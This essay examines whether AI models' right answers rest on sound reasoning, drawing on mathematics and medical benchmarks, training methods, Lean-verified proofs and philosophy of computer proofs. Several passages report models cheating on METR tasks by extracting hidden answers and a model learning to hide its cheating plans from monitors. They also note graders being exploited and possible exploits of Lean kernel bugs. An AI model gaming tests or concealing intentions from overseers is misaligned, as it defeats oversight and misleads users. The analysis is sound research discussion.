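The claims handler can test for a shortcut she already suspects, but not for every possible one, so it would help her to know how often a model's right answers come from bad reasoning. Researchers have measured this in mathematics and medicine by asking experts to grade the arguments that models give with their right answers. The experiments with hints showed that the written argument may not be what produced the answer. But a faulty argument still gives the reader no good reason to believe the answer, so she has to find one elsewhere.

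### Right numbers without proofs

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Suppose a student tries the first five values, gets five primes and concludes that the formula always gives primes. If an examiner asks whether it gives a prime for n = 20, she correctly answers yes. Her reasoning is bad, because for n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. But an examiner who asks only about values below 40 and marks only the answers will give her full marks.

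Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof or Bluff?* that models often generalize from a few small cases in the same way. They gave 11 models the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition that requires full proofs. The best model got 30 per cent of the points and seven got less than 5 per cent, although leading models were already matching top human competitors in contests that require only a numerical answer. Some models also called crucial steps trivial instead of proving them. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human competitors usually know when they haven't.

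USAMO problems are also harder than the ones in those contests, so we can't tell from the low scores how many right answers had bad reasoning behind them. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by taking problems that ask for a final answer and having experienced olympiad competitors check the proofs that came with models' right answers. When they required a valid proof as well as a right answer, OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30 per cent of its score and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8 per cent, though the two had similar scores on answers alone.

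Grading errors may explain some of Gemini's loss. When two graders marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4 per cent of the time, which suggests that each grader is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. If graders reject 5 per cent of valid proofs, their mistakes could account for most of Gemini's loss, but not most of o3's.

Models have improved a great deal since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on a platform called MathArena that regularly tests new models on mathematics, gives these scores from May 2026.

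| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements it didn't claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Each column uses different problems, so we can't subtract one from another to find the rate of faulty reasoning. But final-answer scores are a poor guide to the scores in the other columns. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GPT-5.4 on final answers but much worse on proofs. For the last column, the researchers altered statements from recent mathematics papers to make them false, then asked the models to prove them. A model passed if its response identified the statement as false or acknowledged that it couldn't prove the statement. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always claimed to have a proof.

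*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often current models reach right answers by faulty reasoning. It counts a solution only if the answer is right and a second check, meant to remove lucky answers, finds that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. GPT-5.6 Sol passed both checks on 93.4 per cent of 382 competition problems, so according to these checks it gave a right answer with an incomplete argument on at most 6.6 per cent of them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, passed both on only 8.1 per cent. When the researchers asked models for much shorter proofs, the share passing both checks fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points, because models left out important steps or asserted them without proof.

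Many of the newer figures depend on AI graders, which used to be far too generous. In *Proof or Bluff?*, two of the three AI graders that Petrov and colleagues tried inflated some scores by a factor of about 20. The best graders are now much more accurate. GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6's USAMO proofs the same 47.0 per cent as the final human review, though Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1 per cent. For 48 of 50 proofs in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), an AI grader and a panel of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists agreed on whether the proof solved the problem. Whenever their scores differed, the AI gave the lower score.

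Graders do less well on other kinds of work. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found them too lenient with university-level proofs, because they gave credit for coherent mathematics that had nothing to do with the problem. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a student who worked with the wrong function, which happened to have the same minimum value as the right one. The AI grader noticed the mistake but gave the student nine more points than the human marking scheme allowed.

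### Right diagnoses with wrong descriptions

In 2024, the best-known evidence from medicine concerned GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, gave it 207 multiple-choice image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They asked it to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and reason to an answer. It got 81.6 per cent right, while physicians who couldn't look anything up got 77.8 per cent. But physicians found flaws in its explanations for 35.5 per cent of its right answers, or about 60 of 169.

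The model described the image incorrectly in 27.2 per cent of its right answers. In one case, it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognize that two skin lesions photographed from different angles came from the same disease. It made reasoning errors in 12.4 per cent of its right answers and errors of medical knowledge in 8.9 per cent.

The overall rate is uncertain. Only one physician reviewed each explanation in the main analysis, and when a second reviewed 34 of them, the two agreed only moderately about the image descriptions. Physicians who answered more questions correctly themselves tended to find more flaws, so the others may have missed some. But some flaws may have been harmless. GPT-4V once counted three scans where there were two, and a doctor could make the same mistake and still reason well about what the scans show. Jin and colleagues didn't grade the physicians'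 own explanations, so we can't tell whether physicians do better.

Newer models still give right answers for the wrong reasons. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) asked ten models whether medical images showed typical anatomy. GPT-5 correctly identified 93 of 100 atypical images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 99. But most of the models also called most typical images atypical, and a model that calls everything atypical will get every atypical image right. Even when they were right, most models didn't name the actual abnormality as their reason.

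Other recent studies grade explanations without separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers of a system that advised clinicians in African primary care found incomplete reasoning about possible diagnoses in 15 per cent of responses, but major gaps or misleading information in only 1.6 per cent. In *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, experts gave GPT-5's explanations an average rating of 3.38, compared with 2.93 for the older GPT-4o. Explanations seem to be improving, but we can't tell from these figures whether the 35.5 per cent has fallen.

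### One model and three scores

Sometimes we don't know what a score means until we know how the model got it. METR summarizes a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this is not how long the model can keep running.

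In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts.

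| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The model's outputs are the same in every row. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can pass by any means, and gives a figure well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

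A company that wants software written would be unwise to rely on the last figure, because when a model passes a test by finding the expected answer, the company learns little about what the model will do when there is no answer to find. A security team might care more about that figure, because finding hidden files is also a skill.

### What training rewards

Cheating and lucky guesses can both pay off when developers train a model by rewarding its results. Outcome-based training usually works like this:

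1. The model writes several attempts at a problem with a known answer.
2. A program gives an attempt 1 point if its final answer matches the known one, and 0 points if it doesn't.
3. The training software subtracts the average score from each attempt's score.
4. It then adjusts the model's stored values, so that the words in attempts with a positive result become more probable and the words in attempts with a negative result become less probable.

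In the second step of process-based training, a person or another model grades the reasoning, either as a whole or step by step. In this invented example, a model attempts the same problem four times, and a process grader gives each attempt 1 point for a sound argument or 0 for a faulty one.

| Attempt | Final answer | Argument | Result when graded by answer | Result when graded by argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
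| A | Right | Sound | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| B | Right | Sound | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| C | Right | Faulty | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| D | Wrong | Faulty | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

Outcome-based training encourages every word of attempt C, including the mistakes, as much as it encourages A and B. The model won't necessarily learn to reason badly, because if C's method usually fails on other training problems, the training will discourage it there. But a bad method that works on most of the training problems can persist, just as the student could keep trusting her formula as long as nobody asked her about 40.

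Outcome grading costs little, but it only works on problems whose answers a program can check. Process grading can also work where nobody knows the answer, as long as the grader can recognize a good argument. Expert graders are expensive, and a model can learn to exploit an automated grader's mistakes.

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared training a model on feedback about its reasoning steps with training it on feedback about its final answers. Outcome-based training produced about as many right answers with less labelling, but sound reasoning required grading the steps or using a learned grader that imitated such grades. Compared with the previous best results, they reduced wrong final answers from 16.8 to 12.7 per cent, and the share of right answers reached by faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 per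 cent.

A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used process grades to choose between solutions. They used about 800,000 steps labelled by people to train a grader to predict the probability that each step was right. The grader scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities, so ten steps that were each 95 per cent likely to be right would give a score of about 60 per cent. For each competition problem, it picked the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 attempts. Its picks had the right final answer for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a grader trained only on final answers and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer. The two graders learned from different sets of solutions, but the step grader also did better in smaller experiments that controlled for this.

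In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for the right answer and the right format. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek decided against grading steps, partly because steps are hard to define and partly because models learn to exploit the graders. The related model DeepSeek-R1 got only 2 of the 42 points in the USAMO test by Petrov and colleagues.

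They also noticed an apparent side effect of outcome-based training. Developers often train models to put their answers in a box so that a program can find them easily, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked for a proof. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers met a problem's conditions but put only the number 2 in the box. This is the reverse of a lucky guess, since the reasoning was good but the final answer was wrong.

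DeepSeek returned to grading arguments in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2. It first trained a model to grade proofs, and found that the grader could give a proof the right score for bad reasons, citing faults that weren't there. DeepSeek added a second check on whether the faults were real, then used the improved grader to reward a model for writing proofs and for assessing them honestly. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates, using a large amount of computation. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, another DeepSeek model that used the same procedure scored 86 per cent on the 2025 Putnam. The official jury graded the proofs, and the score would have placed the model among the top three human contestants.

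*QED-Nano* (2026), which is about teaching a very small model to prove theorems, uses a detailed rubric to grade proofs. A proof earns credit for an intermediate claim only if it justifies the claim, and a valid alternative to the expected approach can earn the same points. This shows that a process grader doesn't have to require a particular method.

### Rewards for honest-looking text

Ought, a non-profit research organization, made the broader case for process-based training in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). Its argument runs roughly as follows:

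1. Outcome-based training makes a system better at whatever the developer measures.
2. For many important questions, such as whether a policy will work decades from now, nobody can measure the real outcome in time, so the developer has to measure something else.
3. A capable system may find ways to do well on that measure without doing what people want.
4. If people divide the work into steps they understand and judge the steps, they can assess the work without waiting for the outcome.

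GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating illustrates the third point, since the model could pass METR's tests without doing the work they were supposed to measure. The fourth point depends on how well people can judge reasoning steps. It may also mean giving up methods that work but that nobody understands.

A more serious objection is that rewarding a model for text that looks like good reasoning may only teach it to write such text, because the grader can't see the computation behind it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote about its plans to cheat. When they penalized it for writing such plans, it learned to hide them and kept cheating, so its written reasoning looked better but was a less reliable guide to what it was doing.

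Many safety researchers therefore want developers not to grade models' written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave even when training has taught the model to keep signs of it out of its answers. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see models' written reasoning. METR had already praised the company for not training against that reasoning, though OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

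OpenAI has not always kept to this practice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's report that graders had accidentally seen the written reasoning of some recent models during training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at its current scale doesn't seem to meaningfully reduce this usefulness. Both results are reassuring, but reasoning can help someone predict misbehaviour without fully reporting what led to an answer.

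The arguments for grading proofs and for leaving written reasoning ungraded are compatible, because a developer can ask a model for a proof, grade it strictly, and leave the text the model wrote beforehand out of the grade. Readers then get an argument they can check, and training puts less pressure on the model to make the ungraded text look good. But the proof is part of the model's output. Grading it improves that output without showing how the model reached it, so "process-based training" is a slightly misleading name for this.

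Ought wanted something closer to supervising the process itself. It proposed building systems from separate steps, each doing a small task that people understand. If a later step receives only the written result of an earlier one, it has to work from that text. The objection about honest-looking text is therefore weaker for the links between steps, although the computation within each step may still differ from what the model writes about it.

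### What a flaw predicts

A flaw in an explanation can help a reader decide how far to trust the answer. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 got 159 of 203 exam questions for trainee orthopaedic surgeons right. Its references were fabricated or misrepresented in 22 of the 44 wrong answers, but in only 7 of 44 right answers that the researchers checked. If the other right answers were similar, about 25 of the 159 had a bad reference. The chance that an answer is right is then

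25 / (25 + 22) = 53 per cent

if it has a bad reference, and about 86 per cent if it doesn't. Before checking any references, a reader should be 78 per cent confident. The bad reference needn't have caused the mistake, since a hard question could lead to both, but it is a useful warning either way.

The experiment by Lightman and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because a grader that looked at the steps was better at picking out right answers. Dekoninck and colleagues found something similar with proofs. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and compare them in pairs to choose the best, which raised the proportion of valid proofs from 26 to 47 per cent. This shows that models can recognize good arguments, but because a valid proof was itself the goal, it doesn't show that good arguments lead to more right answers.

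These signs are far from perfect. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes one case in which flawed reasoning led to a right answer and another in which partly correct reasoning led to a wrong one. An instrumentalist would expect such exceptions, since on that view good reasoning only has to make right answers more likely.

None of this evidence shows that process matters for its own sake. Lightman's grader and the orthopaedic references are valuable because they help us find right answers, and knowing about the shortcut helped the claims handler in the same way. To test the constitutive view, we would have to compare two models that always give the same answers, one through good reasoning and the other through bad, so counting right answers could not distinguish them.

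A separate benefit of good reasoning is that people can learn from the model's arguments, so someone might still prefer the model that reasons well. A mathematician who asked for a proof would reject a faulty one even if the theorem were true, but only because she had asked for the argument as well as the conclusion.

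## Answers that can be checked without knowing how they were found

A mathematician who gets a complete proof from a model can check it herself without knowing how the model found it. Some answers are easy to check even though finding them took years. In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture on 2^67 − 1, which Mersenne had wrongly listed as prime. According to a well-known story, Cole silently worked out 2^67 − 1 on the blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same number and sat down. He had spent years of Sundays looking for those factors, but the multiplication was enough to show his audience that he was right, regardless of how he had found them.

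Cole's factors were a certificate, something that comes with an answer and lets others verify it without knowing how it was found. A certificate can be used to verify an answer even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it has nothing to do with how its author reached the answer.

### Pratt's certificate

Two factors are enough to show that a number is composite, but it is less obvious what could quickly show that a number is prime. In 1975, the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt proved that every prime has a short certificate. For p = 2^31 − 1, it consists of the number 7 and the prime factors of p − 1:

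p − 1 = 2 × 3^2 × 7 × 11 × 31 × 151 × 331

The checker then has three things to confirm:

1. The factors are prime, and they multiply to p − 1.
2. 7^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p.
3. 7^((p − 1)/q) does not leave a remainder of 1 for any of the prime factors q.

This is a proof because of the pattern in the remainders that 7, 7^2, 7^3 and so on leave when divided by p. Since one of them is 1, they repeat in a cycle that ends with 1 and has some length k. A power of 7 leaves a remainder of 1 only if its exponent is a multiple of k, so k divides p − 1. If k were smaller than p − 1, it would also divide (p − 1)/q for at least one of the prime factors q, and the third check would have failed, so k must equal p − 1.

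The cycle therefore contains p − 1 different remainders, none of which is 0, so every whole number from 1 to p − 1 appears. If p had a divisor d between 1 and p, some power of 7 in the cycle would leave a remainder of d. Since d divides both p and this remainder, it would divide that power, and so would divide 7^(p − 1), which is a multiple of that power. But 7^(p − 1) is one more than a multiple of p, and therefore one more than a multiple of d, so d can't divide it. So p has no such divisor and is prime.

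This argument works whether the 7 came from Euler, a language model or a coin toss. The checker needs fewer than 500 multiplications to compute the eight powers, while the divider needs about 4,800 divisions. The largest prime factor of p − 1 is 331, which is small enough to test by hand. If p − 1 had very large prime factors, the certificate would also include certificates for them.

Unlike the Miller–Rabin test, these checks never pass a composite number if the checker does them properly. Suppose a forger tries to certify 2,047, which is 23 × 89, using 2 in place of 7. She fails the third check because 2^1023 leaves a remainder of 1, and any other number would also fail at least one check. She could still fool a checker who accepts without proof her false claim that 2,046 is prime. That checker would test only two powers, 2^2046, which leaves a remainder of 1, and 2^1, which leaves 2, so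 2,047 would pass as prime.

### What Lean checks and what it can't

Few theorems have such a short certificate. For most, the nearest equivalent is a complete proof in a language that a computer can check, now mostly Lean. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, a large part of Lean's software translates what a person or model wrote, with all its shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translated proof step by step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing the business.

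Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement says what its author meant. MIT (2026) lecture notes call this specification risk. If a file defined a prime as a number above 1 that no number from 2 to 20 divides, Lean would rightly accept a proof that 2,047 is prime under that definition, although 2,047 is 23 × 89. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a statement that isn't the Riemann Hypothesis. Lean also lets authors add false axioms or skip a proof with the command "sorry", but readers can easily catch this by asking Lean to list every axiom that a proof uses. Someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to read the statement to find out whether it is the right one.

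### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

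About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew had none, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena. Buzzard still advises people to test Lean code written by a model before they rely on it, and in mid-November he noted that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's collection. According to Xataka, his tests check whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

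A week later, a far more famous result passed all four tests. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲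 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI presented a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. It gave the proof both as a written paper and in Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that people outside the company ran the Lean proof through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof isn't a translation of OpenAI's paper. For instance, the paper estimates a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version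 needs five because its argument is different.

Their simplest example of such a mismatch starts with a faulty proof that x^3 − x^2 − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)^2 instead of (x − 1)^2(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement and doesn't compare it with the original argument. So if the original argument is wrong, a model that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it can succeed only by proving the statement a different way.

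Bastounis and his colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem can therefore be well supported while the paper still needs referees. Similarly, the claims handler could find a model's written argument sound without learning how the model had reached its answer. In this case, though, people have checked the hidden argument rather than the one they can read.

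### Tymoczko's argument

Philosophers began to argue about such proofs after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof left well over a thousand arrangements of countries to a computer, whose calculations were too long for anyone to check by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued roughly as follows:

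1. Nobody has gone through the whole proof, and nobody could.
2. So mathematicians accept the computer's part of it only because they trust the computer.
3. They trust the computer because of their experience with machines and programs.
4. So they know the theorem partly from experience, which makes this piece of mathematics partly empirical.

Tymoczko imagined a community of mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. After proving many results in the usual way, Simon starts announcing others without proofs anyone can follow, and his colleagues accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" is the same kind of step. If we trust the computer more than Simon, it is because we have better evidence that it is reliable.

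Paul Teller replied that people need to be able to go through a proof to check it, but that this isn't part of what makes it a proof. In his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what proofs are. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem was nothing new, because anyone who relies on a long calculation already trusts whoever or whatever did it. Someone doing a long division, for example, trusts his own notes on thousands of remainders. Tyler Burge later argued that relying on a computer needn't make knowledge empirical. We need eyes to read a proof on paper, but what we see is not a premise of the proof. He thought a computer could similarly give us access to a result without our experience of computers being what justifies it.

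Teller seems right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko was asking how people know that they have one. Detlefsen and Luker concede his point about that in their reply and extend it to older mathematics. Human referees are fallible too. Xataka reports that 12 of them spent four years on a 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres and said they were "99%" certain of it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent certain of Alpöge's proof. People can doubt whether a proof is valid even though a valid proof leaves no doubt about its conclusion.

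### From the author to the checker

People who accept the Riemann Hypothesis because Lean's checkers accepted the proof need some reason to think that the checkers work, but they don't need to know how Claude found its part. A checker's process is usually easier to assess than a language model's, because a checker is much smaller and does the same kind of thing every time.

Checking an answer is not always easy, though. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and some kinds of bug would let the kernel accept a false proof. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he hasn't yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

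One defence is to use several checkers. If two of them each wrongly accept one faulty proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. If they share a bug, the second adds nothing, like repeating the primality test with the same a. So it helps that different people wrote Lean's checkers in different programming languages.

Another defence is to prove that a checker works. Con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and this proof, under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so we can trust con-leche without knowing how Claude wrote it, and using it to check Claude's mathematics isn't circular. We still have to trust the official kernel, the software that turns con-leche into a running program, and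 the consistency of set theory, which the proof assumes.

So certificates don't support the output-only view. Suppose two people have the same Pratt certificate for 2^31 − 1, and both accept that the number is prime. If one has checked the certificate carefully, while the other has skipped the powers of 7 and accepts the result because the certificate looks impressive, only the first has a well-founded belief.

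A certificate also supports only the answer that comes with it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced nearly every manuscript from a single prompt. In the article, Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who also helped verify Alpöge's proof, says people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. Lean can show that a theorem is true, but not how many attempts the proof took, and anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem needs to know both.

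### When the tests are wrong

Most people check computer programs with tests, not proofs. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The programmer who asked a model about her function for counting days could test it on 28 February to 1 March, which should give 1 day in 2023 and 2 days in 2024. This test is too loose, because a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year would pass it but give the wrong number of days for 2100, which is not a leap year. A test that accepts only the text "2 days" is too strict if nobody asked for text, because it rejects a correct function that returns the number 2.

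Suppose 100 people write this function, and 60 get it right. A loose test might pass half the wrong programs, and a strict one might reject half the right ones.

| Test | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are right | Share of failing programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Too loose | 60 | 20 | 75% | 0% |
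| Too strict | 30 | 0 | 100% | 43% |

Someone who wants to use a program that has passed its tests should worry mainly that the tests were too loose. Overly strict tests matter more to someone comparing models by their scores, because such tests fail correct programs.

OpenAI audited two widely used collections of programming tasks in 2026, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In both, a model must fix a problem in real software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other problems, since faulty tests are one reason models fail. But even if the tests for all the other problems were sound, a model could write correct code and still fail on about 82 of the 500 problems.

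The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A fix that a model remembers repairs the software as well as one it worked out, but the difference matters to anyone who uses the score to predict how the model will do on new problems. The two faults may also make each other worse. If a strict test requires a detail that appears only in the original fix, a model that remembers the fix can pass while one that solves the problem itself fails.

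### From proofs to moral advice

People can sometimes prove that a program is correct, but de Moura says this used to cost ten times as much as writing the program, so it was worth doing only in critical areas such as cryptography. Many other kinds of answer can't be proved correct.

| Answer | What people can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Every step | Whether the statement says what they meant |
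| Computer program | What it does with chosen inputs | What it does with other inputs |
| Diagnosis | Further tests, and how the illness develops | Whether those tests were accurate |
| Forecast | What happens | Whether the stated probability was right |
| Moral advice | Its facts and its logic | Whether its moral assumptions are right |

A doctor can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, but biopsies are sometimes wrong. If she treats the patient and he recovers, he may have had the illness she diagnosed, or another one that would have passed without treatment.

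A dry day does not show that a forecaster was wrong to give a 70 per cent chance of rain. We can look at 100 days for which she gave the same forecast and see whether it rained on about 70 of them, but checking her answers this way tests her method rather than today's forecast. When the outcome is decades away, people can judge a forecast only by the argument for it and the forecaster's record on other questions.

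Suppose someone asks a model whether he may break a promise to a friend in order to look after his sick brother. He can check how ill his brother is, and whether the model's argument is consistent. But nothing that happens later will show that the advice was right, because he may have wronged his friend even if everything turns out well. He can also test the argument against other cases, for example by asking whether he would accept the same excuse from the friend. This may change his mind, but people who do it carefully often still disagree.

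The order in the table is rough. We can check tomorrow's weather forecast sooner than the diagnosis of a slow disease, and a mathematical conjecture that nobody can prove is harder to check than either. But in general, the harder an answer is to check, the more people depend on what they know about its source.

### Knowing that and knowing why

Even a perfect check may not give people the understanding they want. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand his own proof. Maynard said of the Riemann Hypothesis that "We really wanted to know why it was true", since almost nobody had doubted that it was. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari defended Alpöge, but he too thinks that people can now have a proof without understanding it. For most of the history of mathematics,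 people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so they usually gained some understanding from checking it.

Long before computers, some proofs explained more than others. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, we can write them in a row, then again underneath in reverse order. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two rows total 10,100 and one row totals 5,050. We can also use the formula n(n + 1)/2, which we prove by showing that it holds for 1 and that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Both methods are proofs, but many people feel that only the columns show why the answer is 5,050.

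Pratt's certificate explains little. Someone who has checked it knows that 2^31 − 1 is prime, but probably couldn't say why 7 works and 2 doesn't. Euler's proof explains more, because the theorem behind it limits the possible divisors of every number of this kind. But Euler still had to try the remaining candidates one by one, and perhaps there is no deeper reason why none of them divides this number.

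A listener can learn that a theorem is true by taking someone's word for it, but to understand it he has to follow the argument and see how its parts fit together. Alison Hills has argued that the same is true of morality. Someone who does the right thing only because an adviser told him to may know that it is right without understanding why, and she thinks he then falls short of acting well. If she is right, a person who asks for moral advice has a reason to want the argument besides using it to check the answer.

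A reader can believe the theorem without understanding why it is true, so reasoning here seems to be more than a means to the right belief. But the reasoning she needs is her own. If she followed the proof, she would understand the sum equally well whether a mathematician had thought of the columns or a model had found them by trying millions of arrangements at random. Hedden could add that even her reasoning is only a human way of reaching understanding, and that an ideal agent would see how everything fits together without working through it.
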